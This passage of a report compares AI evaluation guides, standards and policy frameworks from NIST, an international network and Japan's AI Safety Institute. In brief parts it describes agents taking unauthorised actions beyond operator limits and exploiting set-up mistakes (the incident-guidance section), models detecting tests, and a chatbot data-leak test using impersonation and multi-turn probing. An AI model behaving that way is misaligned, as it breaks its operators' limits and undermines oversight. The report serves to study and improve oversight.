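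The researchers also describe reliability as independent of capability, but the two can't be fully independent for very accurate agents. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks must get the same outcome on two attempts at least 90% of the time, however its failures are spread. But most agents are less accurate than that on difficult work, where the two measures can differ a lot.

### The civil rights coalition's requests

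Eighteen organisations signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried out the draft by asking several language models to recommend houses to potential buyers, then looking for racial bias and for "steering", which means directing people towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race.

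The letter describes what went wrong in the trial but gives no scores. Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect steering, so a tester could follow NIST's advice on running a test and analysing the results and still miss the harm that mattered most. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure.

In the trial, automated scoring missed invented information and faulty prompts that people found by checking the raw data. The alliance also worried that a developer could withdraw the model that marked the answers, which would break the test.

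The coalition wanted testers to look for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means giving people different answers because of a characteristic such as race or religion. A tester could send a model 500 pairs of buyer profiles that are identical except for a sign of the buyer's race, and compare the houses it recommends. Disparate impact means harming one group more than another, even when the same rule applies to everyone. For example, a model that suggests houses near a buyer's current address could reproduce old patterns of segregation without using the buyer's race.

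For the same reason, the coalition wanted separate results for each group. If a model gives good answers to 95% of people in a group that makes up four fifths of its users, and to 70% of everyone else, its overall average is 90%, which hides the difference between them.

Some of the coalition's requests went beyond measurement. It asked for monitoring after release, advice on what to do when testing reveals harm, and stricter standards in areas such as housing, lending and employment. It also wanted legal and compliance staff to help set a test's aims, and NIST to put resources into new benchmarks.

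The requests for paired tests and separate results would fit easily into a technical guide. J-AISI's evaluation guide already covers whether an answer changes with a person's nationality when it shouldn't. But NIST cannot make an assessment mandatory through a voluntary guide. Advice on what to do with a harmful system is closer to policy, so NIST could reasonably put that advice in another document. However, the coalition points out that developers often improve their models on whatever the accepted tests measure. If discrimination is missing from the main guide, developers may put less work into preventing it.

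### What happened to the comments

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The Network still linked to the January draft in a document it published in July, and NIST's list of the centre's updates shows no final version. The list is weak evidence, because it also leaves out the January draft. There is also no known public reply to the Princeton researchers or the civil rights coalition, so it is impossible to say whether their arguments changed anything.

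The evidence is slightly better for an older guide, NIST AI 800-1, which covers how developers can manage the risk of people deliberately misusing their models. NIST released the first draft on 26 July 2024. The software industry association SIIA responded that nobody could yet measure some of these risks properly, and suggested labelling a practice "aspirational" if NIST had no technical guidance on how to do it.

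A second draft followed in January 2025, with comments open until 15 March, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). People could comment through a public docket as well as by email. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. That feedback may not have caused the changes, since others may have asked for the same things. NIST's list of updates includes no final version of this guide either.

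### Newer guidance on uplift and incidents

On 24 November 2026, the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST SP 2400-801. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027, a period of 90 days compared with 60 for AI 800-2. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in titles instead of "AI".

In January, CAISI said it expected to write guides for other kinds of evaluation. An uplift study is harder to reduce to a fixed procedure than a benchmark, because its results depend on people. Testers have to decide how many volunteers to recruit, how much practice the volunteers get with the model, and what the comparison group may use. Even then, the result can be very uncertain, as it was in UK AISI's virus study.

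NIST's rules for comments differ from one draft to another:

| Document | Subject | Open for comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | 30 January to 31 March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | A general framework for testing AI | 7 August to 6 October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Terms for attacks on AI systems and defences | 9 November to 18 December 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |

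NIST warned that it might release the comments on AI 200-2 but had no plans to release those on AI 800-2. The draft on attacks, which NIST (2026) announced in a bulletin, had the shortest comment period, at less than six weeks.

The US government skipped the draft stage for its guidance on incidents. In October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) as version 1.0. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

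The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The agent is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident a computer system is the target. An unauthorised payment or an unwanted email to a stranger could count. The agencies would not treat an attacker's hidden instruction as the main cause of a control incident, because an agent tricked by one has in a sense been told what to do. Most of what happened in UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 would probably meet the definition.

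The ten voluntary practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The advice includes giving an agent access only to what it needs, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and using computers that are discarded after one test. Organisations should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report an incident. Later practices deal with notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

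Publishing directly saved at least the two months that a comment period usually takes. But outsiders had no draft to check for gaps, and at least one remains. The agencies tell organisations to score incidents by severity, but list severity scores as future work. Until they complete that work, two companies could give the same incident very different scores.

Outsiders had an earlier chance to discuss the subject at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST published the report on 2 November, after the guidance had come out, and it is unclear how much the discussion influenced the ten practices.

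### How the Network reaches agreement

A guide from the Network needs the support of ten members with different laws, languages and budgets. In December 2025, the US centre hosted members, companies and technical organisations in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They looked for testing practices they could all support and questions nobody could yet answer.

The Network published both lists in February 2026. Listing the open questions separately let members publish what they agreed on without settling the rest. NIST described the result as a preliminary consensus that reflected many of its own efforts, including the then two-week-old draft of AI 800-2. It also said the US centre would keep promoting US interests in the Network's discussions.

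The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor the user of a system. The American draft, AI 800-2, clearly influenced it. The Network names the draft as its most notable source and often refers readers to it for details. The guide's headings also follow the draft's first two stages almost exactly, from defining the objective to looking for bugs.

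The Network therefore built on a draft that NIST had not finalised. This saved time, but a weakness in the draft could easily pass into the international guide. On reliability, the Network partly adopted the Princeton researchers' position. It recommends several attempts at each question and mentions worst-case results for assessing risk, but still lets the budget determine the number of attempts. It refers readers to the Princeton group's paper for more on the reliability of agents.

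### What the Network recommends

Before choosing a test, evaluators should write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that a benchmark measures it, ideally by reading some of the questions. The Network warns that automatic marking can affect this choice, because testers may start to measure whatever is easy to score by machine. For example, a tester interested in whether medical advice is helpful might end up measuring whether it mentions the right drug.

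The guide also addresses the conflict between keeping prompts comparable and getting good performance from each model. Evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same rules, but they can use different prompts if they want to find out what each model can do at its best.

The Network calls refining prompts on the test questions one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

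| Set | Suggested size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 questions | Get a first impression of how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% | Improve the prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | Produce the published score |

With a small benchmark, these proportions could leave too few questions for a precise final score. A tester with 200 questions might use 4 to explore, 150 to tune and 46 for the final score. If the model answers consistently and gets about 70% of the 46 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on questions of this kind is roughly 57% to 83%. Using all 200 for the final score would narrow the interval to about 64% to 76%. The Network says in a footnote that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. A tester with a small benchmark would do better to tune on far fewer questions than the percentages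 suggest.

Some of the other advice addresses problems that institutes had run into in joint testing. Evaluators should keep full records of each run, including every setting and the marking model's work. They should compare automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample. They should also start with small runs and compare the results with published scores, because a company hosting a model may run a version that performs worse than the original.

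The Network still does not know whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, or which steps a tester with little money should take first. These gaps matter in a guide for outside testers, who often have small budgets. Researchers also can't yet measure how often a model detects that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this.

### What the Network leaves out

The guide covers only automated tests, mostly existing tests of capability. The Network chose these because new testing firms are likely to start with them. The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, uplift studies and advice on building new tests, though later publications may cover some of these areas.

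It gives a specific reason only for agents. Many of the same practices apply, but testers must also design the agent's tools and its closed environment, and measure its reliability. The Network considers other documents, including AI 800-2, more thorough on these points. It excludes red teaming even when software can do it by simply counting refusals.

Interpreting results is also out of scope, and the Network does not explain why. The international guide has no section matching NIST's third stage, on analysis and reporting, and offers only brief advice on it, such as giving a margin of error. A likely reason is that interpretation soon leads to policy. Ten governments would find it much easier to agree that a tester should record the token limit than that a 32% score on a hacking test is too dangerous for release.

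The guide also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The housing alliance's test for steering was one. A testing firm that relied only on the Network's guide would get little help testing for discrimination, even though its customers might care more about discrimination than about graduate-level science questions.

### From a guide to an international standard

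SC 42, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, writes international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. Its voting members are national standards organisations rather than AI safety institutes. The US member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. An institute that wants its guide to become a standard must therefore work through its national body and persuade other countries' experts.

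A national body can propose a project, and other members vote on whether to start it. If enough of them agree and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it. The national bodies then vote on a revised draft. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Experts deal with the remaining comments, and there is sometimes another vote, before ISO and IEC publish the standard. The process commonly takes about three years.

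NIST is trying to shorten the early part of the process with "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. The first two subjects were testing and documentation. NIST published an outline of the testing document in 2025 and took comments until 12 September for use in the first full draft. The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the approach because it expected the result to be voluntary standards based on industry's expertise (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*).

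The contents of AI 800-2 could feed into a standard on testing, although the document is not a zero draft. They would probably become more general in the process. In AI 800-2, NIST advises testers on details such as the number of attempts at each question. One clause in NIST's outline for the testing standard is meant to help organisations define their objectives, turn them into requirements and choose suitable methods. The clause would apply to a medical scanner as well as a chatbot, but a tester would still need a separate guide to run the test.

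Guides can also use terms from standards. The glossary in AI 800-2 adapts its definition of robustness from a 2022 ISO/IEC document, so testers who use either text should mean roughly the same thing by the word.

The routes differ in speed, precision and authority:

| Route | Time taken | Level of detail | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies publish directly (incident guidance) | No time for public comment | Specific controls | Voluntary advice from three US agencies |
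| Public comment (AI 800-2) | Apparently still a draft after ten months | Detailed advice on settings and statistics | Voluntary advice from one US agency |
| Agreement in the Network | About seven months from the San Diego meeting to the guide | Practical advice, with many references to NIST for more | Voluntary advice with the support of ten members |
| ISO/IEC standard | Commonly about three years | General enough for many systems and countries | Voluntary, but contracts and laws can require it |

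At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task the best models can complete would grow about 200-fold in the three years a committee takes to write a standard. A fixed token limit would be out of date before publication, so a standard is better suited to lasting rules, such as a requirement to report the limit and the reason for choosing it.

A standard must also be precise enough for an auditor to decide whether a company has met each requirement. ISO marks requirements with the word "shall", whereas the Network says that evaluators "should consider" running a small trial first. A tester could consider a trial and decide against it, so an auditor could not fail anyone for skipping the trial. To turn this advice into a requirement, a committee would have to say when a trial is necessary and what record proves that it took place.

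Formal status also doesn't show that a standard works. In a report on AI standards, NIST sketches a way to evaluate whether standards achieve aims such as reducing harm and encouraging innovation. Such an evaluation would need evidence of what companies did differently after adopting a standard, and J-AISI lacks that evidence for its own guides.

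## How policy frameworks differ from technical guides

Technical guides usually become more general when committees turn them into standards, but policy frameworks are general from the start so that banks, hospitals and software companies can use the same document. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, J-AISI's guides for chief AI officers and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are all policy frameworks, but they differ in who writes them and in how easily an outsider can tell whether a company has followed them.

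### Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

The current text is *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026). Japan's economy ministry and its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications first published the Guidelines in April 2024, merging three older documents. The ministries chose not to make the Guidelines binding because AI changes faster than governments can pass laws and because detailed legal duties might discourage innovation.

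The Guidelines explain in their main text what kind of society AI should serve and what businesses should do about it, and suggest in an appendix how to do it. Businesses are individually responsible for seven of the ten principles: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They work on the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) with the rest of society. The Guidelines then add points for developers, providers (businesses that build AI into a product or service) and business users. For example, under point P-5 ii, providers should keep up with new methods of attack and deal with weaknesses in their systems.

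The ministries decide the content of the Guidelines. According to their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), they consulted about 100 experts and the public, and used a review committee and working groups made up mainly of practitioners. J-AISI can influence the wording through a study group on the Guidelines that it runs jointly with the economy ministry, but it does not make the final decision.

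It is hard to know whether a company has followed the Guidelines. The ministries ask businesses to explain regularly to customers, suppliers and others how they are applying the principles, but nobody outside the company has to check the explanation. The appendix includes a worksheet that companies can adapt or use in part and a checklist that they fill in themselves (the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"*, 2026), so two companies could tick the same box after very different amounts of work.

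There is slightly more public evidence about developers of the most advanced systems. The Guidelines encourage these developers to report on how they follow a G7 code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the reports. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted one, including nine Japanese companies. Readers can compare the reports, though each company is describing its own conduct.

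### The guides for chief AI officers

In March 2026, J-AISI published guidance for private companies on the role of chief AI officer, the senior manager responsible for an organisation's use of AI. It had released a draft less than six weeks earlier. This time J-AISI decided the content, and its secretariat is listed as the draft's author.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026) is mainly for chief AI officers and the people who appoint them. It describes the officer's role as setting the company's AI strategy and overseeing how the company plans, develops, buys and introduces AI. The institute's *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026) is for the officer's staff, other senior executives, and departments such as legal, IT and human resources. Together, the guides cover job descriptions, procedures, templates,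 performance indicators, audits and internal reporting.

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, policy frameworks do not give detailed technical specifications for algorithms or models. They are still quite detailed, so the amount of detail does not distinguish them from technical guides. Following a framework's steps gives a company an appointment, a procedure or an audit report, while following the red teaming guide gives it a record of how an AI system behaved.

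An outsider with access to the company could check fairly easily whether it had appointed an officer, what authority the officer had and whether the audits took place. None of this would be good evidence about the AI itself, because a company could have an excellent officer and still have a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023, after public consultation. The framework is voluntary and covers organisations in any industry. It groups AI risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

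Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. Under Govern, the bank decides who is responsible and what rules they must follow. Under Map, it works out how the system will be used and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests for problems such as wrong decisions or discrimination. Under Manage, it decides which problems to fix first and what to do if the system fails.

NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests, AI 800-2, belongs mostly under Measure. The framework tells the bank to test its system, and AI 800-2 explains to the bank's technical staff how to run one kind of test.

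NIST sets no passing score for the framework and does not certify organisations that follow it. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The bank could show its records to a customer or a court as evidence that it had worked carefully.

### Matching one framework to another

A crosswalk matches the clauses of one document to those of another, which helps companies that work in both Japan and the United States follow both countries' frameworks without duplicating work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's (2025) overview of its work lists two crosswalks between the Japanese Guidelines and the NIST framework. The first came out on 30 April 2024, 11 days after the Guidelines, and the second on 18 September. The Framework Team was responsible for crosswalks.

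Matching clauses between the two documents requires comparing what their terms mean, because the same word can cover different things. NIST uses "transparency" for information about what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. The Japanese ministries put all three under "transparency", along with keeping logs so that someone can check the system later. A company that matched the documents by their headings would think it had covered the whole Japanese principle when it had covered only part.

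A crosswalk can save a company a lot of repeated paperwork, but it is not evidence that either framework makes AI safer. Two matching clauses may require very different amounts of effort. A crosswalk also goes out of date when either document changes, and the ministries have revised the Guidelines at least twice since the first crosswalk.

J-AISI now wants to standardise how people make crosswalks and extend the method to other resources, including evaluation datasets. This would bring technical staff into the work, because matching a dataset to a clause about privacy would require checking that the questions test whether a system protects personal information.

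Governments also have diplomatic reasons to compare frameworks. In October 2025, Japan and the United States signed a memorandum on technology, agreeing to improve their understanding of each other's frameworks and to harmonise practices where necessary. The memorandum also covers joint technical work between J-AISI and the US centre on how to measure AI.

### Work that lies between the two

J-AISI's activity map is on the Technology Team's task list, but making it doesn't require testing an AI system. Staff made the map by comparing important publications on AI safety to find overlooked areas and connections between different kinds of work. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) show six documents on the map, including the chief AI officer guidebook, the AI Guidelines for Business, and the evaluation and red teaming guides. J-AISI also planned an academic paper on using the map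 to analyse policy documents automatically, which would need programmers even though the material is policy.

The need for both policy and technical work is even clearer in conformity assessment. Someone has to decide what to require of a company or product, and someone has to check whether it meets the requirement. Usually, a certification body checks the company, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. In January 2026, a Japanese accreditation body approved the country's first two certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001.

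The usual methods of conformity assessment do not suit AI very well, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's working group report *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026). Assessors normally look at an organisation, a product or a person separately, and at one point in time, but an AI service may depend on several companies and change after the assessment.

One of the working group's examples is a robot that serves food in a restaurant under a manager's supervision. A customer might suddenly step into its path. Assessing the company's management would not show whether the robot stops in time, and testing the robot would not show whether the manager knows what to do when it fails. The group's provisional answer is to combine an assessment of the organisation with separate evaluations of the machine and the people who work with it.

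Microsoft and the consultancy EY have proposed a similar combination, called joint certification. The working group points out that the European CE mark already involves assessing a product and its maker together. In its view, the harder problem is that AI systems change much more often than most products.

The group also had trouble turning aims into measurements. Its members found that words such as "appropriate" were hard to define and that the outputs of different AI services varied too much for one common test. The group has not settled who should own a Japanese certification scheme and wants the ministries to help decide.

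### The main differences

The table compares typical documents of each kind.

| | Policy framework | Technical guide |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What should an organisation aim for, and who is responsible? | How can a tester find out what this system does? |
| Evidence used | Laws, international agreements, past incidents, consultation | Trials of the procedure, known attacks, research on measurement |
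| Skills needed | Law, risk management, comparing guidelines, negotiation | Programming, statistics, attack techniques, knowledge of AI models |
| Intended reader | Executives, managers, legal and compliance staff | Developers and testers |
| Authority | Usually voluntary; comes from the ministry or agency and the consultation behind it | Usually voluntary; comes from the institute's expertise and from evidence that the method works |
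| Pace of revision | Japan's Guidelines: two main revisions in 23 months | J-AISI's evaluation guide: two main revisions in 22 months |
| What counts as an error | A conflict with the law, a risk that nobody is responsible for, a duty that nobody can carry out | A step that does not work, a wrong formula, a method that gives misleading results |

In Japan, the policy guidelines and the technical guides have changed at almost the same rate. This is perhaps the most surprising row in the table, because technical details go out of date faster than principles, so technical guides should need more frequent revision. The ministries treat their Guidelines as a "living document" and plan to keep updating them, while J-AISI has to find time for revisions among its other work. The NIST framework has changed more slowly. In April 2026, J-AISI's working group was still citing version 1.0, which was more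 than three years old.

Technical guides and policy frameworks differ more reliably in how people discover their errors. A tester can often find a faulty step in a technical guide by following it. If a framework assigns a duty to the wrong person, the mistake may not become obvious until something goes wrong and everyone believes someone else was responsible.

### One risk in three documents

Suppose an online shop builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The chatbot can look up orders, and the shop worries that it might give one customer another customer's address. Under the Japanese Guidelines, the shop is a provider.

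The first row of the table paraphrases two points from the Guidelines. The other two rows are invented, although the one for the technical guide builds on J-AISI's question about whether a tester can identify someone by combining several answers.

| Document | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Policy framework | Build privacy protection into the system throughout its introduction, for example by restricting access to personal data. Collect information about privacy violations, and work out how to prevent them from happening again. |
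| Technical guide | Create 200 fictional customers. Log in as one customer and try to get each of the others' addresses in three ways: ask directly, claim to be the person's spouse, and ask for small pieces of information over several messages. Start a new conversation each time. Count any part of the address as a leak. Have a person check a sample of the automatic marks. |
| Test report | Version 2.3 of the chatbot leaked an address in 0 of 199 direct requests, 6 of 199 requests from a supposed spouse and 18 of 199 requests spread over several messages. The testers did not try instructions hidden in documents. |

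The framework would be the most useful of the three to the shop's managers before they had built anything. It also covers things that a leak test does not. The Guidelines ask businesses to name a responsible person, publish a privacy policy and warn users about entering personal data. They also refer businesses to Japan's privacy law, which binds the shop whether or not it follows the Guidelines.

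Another tester could use the technical guide to repeat the work and get comparable results. Because the customers are fictional, the test can't expose anyone's real address.

The report contains the only evidence about this chatbot. Requests spread over several messages produced leaks about 9% of the time, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 13%. Direct requests produced no leaks in 199 attempts, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since a true leak rate of 1.5% would still give that result about 5% of the time.

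None of the three documents would tell the managers whether to launch the chatbot. The Guidelines define AI governance partly as keeping risks at "levels acceptable to stakeholders", but give no number. The shop and its customers are both stakeholders and may well disagree about what is acceptable.

### Value judgements in technical work

The report on the chatbot looks purely factual, but the testers had to make several choices that no measurement could settle for them.

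The testers chose which harm to look for. A list of past purchases can be as sensitive as an address, for example if it includes medicines. If the testers had also counted purchases, they might have found many more leaks from the same chatbot. Some choices of this kind in J-AISI's evaluation guide come from policy, because the guide is based on the AI Guidelines for Business. The housing alliance's objection to NIST's draft was also about which harms testers look for.

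The testers also chose how many attempts of each kind to make. With equal numbers, the chatbot leaked an address in 24 of 597 attempts, or about 4%. If two thirds of the attempts had been direct requests, the overall rate would have been about 2%. Both figures would be correct. The testers can avoid misleading anyone by reporting the rate for each kind of request, but a manager may remember only the overall figure.

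Setting a pass mark involves a judgement about how bad different mistakes are. An automatic marker, for example, might estimate the probability p that an answer contains personal data, and the testers have to decide how high p must be before they count the answer as a leak. Let M be the harm of missing a real leak and F the cost of a false alarm. Counting the answer as a leak is the better choice when

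p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

The cut-off is 10% if missing a leak is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Two testers with the same data and the same marker can therefore report different numbers of leaks without either making a technical mistake. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. How much evidence people should demand before accepting a claim depends partly on the consequences of being wrong.

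The word "should" in a technical guide can depend on a similar unstated judgement. "Testers should repeat each question five times" is good advice if the extra precision is worth the cost, but a company with little money may then be unable to test another risk at all. Writing the guide therefore involves either weighing the extra precision against testing another risk or leaving that choice to the reader.

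Not all technical work is policy. The testers' values influenced what they counted, but not whether the chatbot printed a particular address in a particular conversation. Anyone who doubts that result can read the transcript or run the test again. Whether a 9% leak rate is acceptable is a policy question that further testing could not settle.

Testers should make their choices visible by defining a leak, giving separate rates for each kind of attempt, and showing how the number of leaks changes with the cut-off. The managers can then decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, instead of unknowingly accepting the testers' judgement.

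### What frameworks assume about measurement

Policy frameworks also depend on technical claims, often without stating them. The Japanese Guidelines ask providers to evaluate their systems regularly for bias, and ask businesses to decide whether any bias they cannot avoid is acceptable. A business can do this only if it can detect the bias and estimate its size.

An unreliable test can make an honest company's report wrong. For example, a company that relied on the automatic marker from J-AISI's Japanese tests could miss about half of the problems and still tell its customers in good faith that it was following the safety principle.

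In another example, the Guidelines ask businesses to store, as far as possible, the reasons for an AI system's decisions. A lawyer investigating an accident would want these records, but a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, so a company can store all of it and still not know why the model acted as it did.

The ministries acknowledge that the principles can conflict. In the section for developers, they warn that focusing too much on accuracy can harm privacy or fairness, and that focusing too much on privacy can harm transparency. They leave the developer to strike a balance. Test results could show how much accuracy a model loses when its developer removes personal data from the training material, but the developer would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

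The distinction between technical and policy work is more accurate when applied to particular claims than to whole documents or teams. The same page can contain "the chatbot leaked 18 addresses", which is a technical claim, and "the shop should not launch it", which is a policy claim that depends partly on the first.

### Why J-AISI files its technical guides under "framework"

J-AISI's website seems to contradict this distinction. The web addresses of the evaluation guide and the red teaming guide contain "output_framework", as do those of the chief AI officer guides. The activity map and the open-source testing tool are under "output_information", and the catalogue of known attacks is under "output_security".

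The label does not reliably identify the team that did the work. In January 2025, J-AISI listed red teaming methods as a task of the Technology Team, but the red teaming guide is labelled "framework".

A better explanation is that J-AISI uses the word "framework" loosely. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) call the red teaming guide "a basic framework for considerations". The working group on conformity assessment sorts Japan's AI documents into four layers: strategies, laws, guidelines, and "handbooks and frameworks" (手引き・フレームワーク). It puts the AI Guidelines for Business in the third layer and J-AISI's evaluation and red teaming guides in the fourth, which is closest to practice. In this scheme, a "framework" is a practical aid for carrying out the policy that a "guideline" sets.

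The website's labels may also depend on how finished a document is. The Japan AI Safety Institute listed the draft chief AI officer guides under "Information" and the final versions under "Framework". The activity map, which J-AISI calls a discussion paper, fits this pattern. A guide to evaluating AI in healthcare does not, because J-AISI listed it under "Information" in April 2026 without marking it as a draft. Either way, the labels are weak evidence that J-AISI regards its testing guides as policy documents.

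## How countries divide technical and policy work

An institute's organisation chart is better evidence of how it separates technical work from policy than its web address is, because the chart shows who sets the questions and who receives the answers.

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone attack the power grid. Officials have to turn this into a question testers can answer. Someone has to get access to the model and test it, and the result has to reach a person who can act on it. In the United Kingdom, all of this can happen within one ministry. In Japan, the question may pass through a council of ministries, a committee, an agency and a private contractor.

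### Japan: a council, a committee and a secretariat

Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) dated July 2026 describe three levels. At the top, a council run by the Cabinet Office considers government policy on AI safety. Its members are 12 ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies. Below the council, a steering committee reviews J-AISI's plans. Its chair is Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's executive director and also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. The secretariat does the work from inside IPA, an information technology agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. J-AISI then reports its plans and results to the council.

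Formally, the ministries decide and the secretariat carries out their decisions, but ministry staff take part in both. The Japanese-language chart from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) shows that the ministries send division heads to the steering committee and lend staff to the secretariat. An economy ministry official could help frame the question about the power grid, and a colleague on loan to J-AISI could help answer it.

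Funding can also pass through several organisations. In one programme for guides, tools and benchmarks, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) transfers funds to the economy ministry, which gives them to IPA, which pays private companies to do some of the work. The people who write the test questions may therefore be three steps away from the officials who wanted them. The programme aims to increase private investment in AI, so even its most technical products serve an economic policy. According to J-AISI, the private think tank Mitsubishi Research Institute also runs the office of the working group that tries out safety evaluation in particular industries.

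In its March 2026 report, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The different rules would be a particular problem when testing an unreleased model, because a tester might find a weakness that only a few people should know about. The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to control who sees such information.

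J-AISI also shares technical work with other public bodies. One of its partners, the national research institute NICT, is developing a system that automatically and repeatedly checks AI models with borderline questions. In October 2026, NICT announced a project with two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, to put the system into use, which they hope to have running in the next financial year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

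In April, Japan's Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI had not managed to direct the safety work of the national research institutes and was only using their results. During consultation on its plan, the Cabinet Office received a request for a regular forum where the partner institutes could speak frankly. It now intends to list what the partners already do and have J-AISI look for gaps.

### What reaches the ministries

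J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a summary of its work in the 2025 financial year, begins with revised guides, the open-source evaluation tool and the task force that tried the tool. Officials can learn from this what J-AISI has produced, but not what any AI model can do. J-AISI had little else to report at the time because it had done few tests of its own.

In a summer 2026 draft revision of the AI Basic Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) proposes a mechanism for connecting evaluation results to laws, guidelines and the way ministries work. The findings would go to the AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to, and ministries would then review their own rules. The proposal suggests that no dependable route of this kind existed before.

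Japan's government planned to seek Cabinet approval for the draft after public comment, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Under the draft, ministries would review their rules voluntarily, so a worrying test result would not oblige any of them to change anything.

### Six teams become three

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) reorganised its secretariat between the end of March and the beginning of July 2026. The table compares the six old teams and their duties, as J-AISI described them in August 2025, to the July 2026 organisation chart.

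| Team | Duties in August 2025 | On the July 2026 chart? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | Plans, budget, publicity, training, coordination | Yes |
| Framework | An evaluation framework for AI safety; making Japan's AI governance compatible with other countries' | No |
| Technology | Evaluation methods and test environments | No |
| Security | Attacks on AI systems; a way to classify security incidents | Yes in English; in Japanese, "safety verification group" |
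| Standards | Methods of conformity assessment; a Japanese scheme for using them | No |
| Utilisation | The industry working group; research on uses of AI | No |
| Evaluation and research | (did not exist) | Yes |

The July slides do not list the new groups' duties, so it is unclear who took over the framework and standards work. The evaluation and research group is the most likely to have taken over much of it. The Framework Team worked on the overall design of evaluations and the Technology Team on their methods, so it would make sense to combine them. Some of the governance work may have gone to the strategy and planning group instead. J-AISI's list of senior staff now includes an "executive officer for strategy governance", a post that was not on the August 2025 list.

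The work itself has continued. The working group on conformity assessment still appears on the July chart, and J-AISI published a new version of its evaluation guide the same month. In April, the Cabinet Office also gave J-AISI a role in developing international standards and a possible certification scheme.

If the evaluation and research group did absorb both teams, the split between "guide development" and "technical guide development" no longer matches any division within the organisation. Technical verification has become more prominent. It was one of the Technology Team's five tasks in March, and by July a whole group had the word 検証 (verification) in its Japanese name. Without a list of the group's duties, however, the name is at most evidence of an intention.

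### Doubling the staff

J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also had jobs at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. In December 2025, the prime minister had called for about 200, to match the UK. The Cabinet Office plans to have 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year, but its road map has no date for reaching 200.

The government has provided ¥8.8 billion for the expansion in a supplementary budget, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. Some of this will pay for J-AISI's own evaluation tools, computing power and a dedicated test environment. Some will go to AIST, another national research institute, for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

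The Cabinet Office is looking for new staff in two ways. J-AISI is hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers, and the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years. It had provisionally divided the 13 posts as follows:

- five for safety guidelines in fields such as healthcare and finance, data quality and certification;
- three for AI security and national security;
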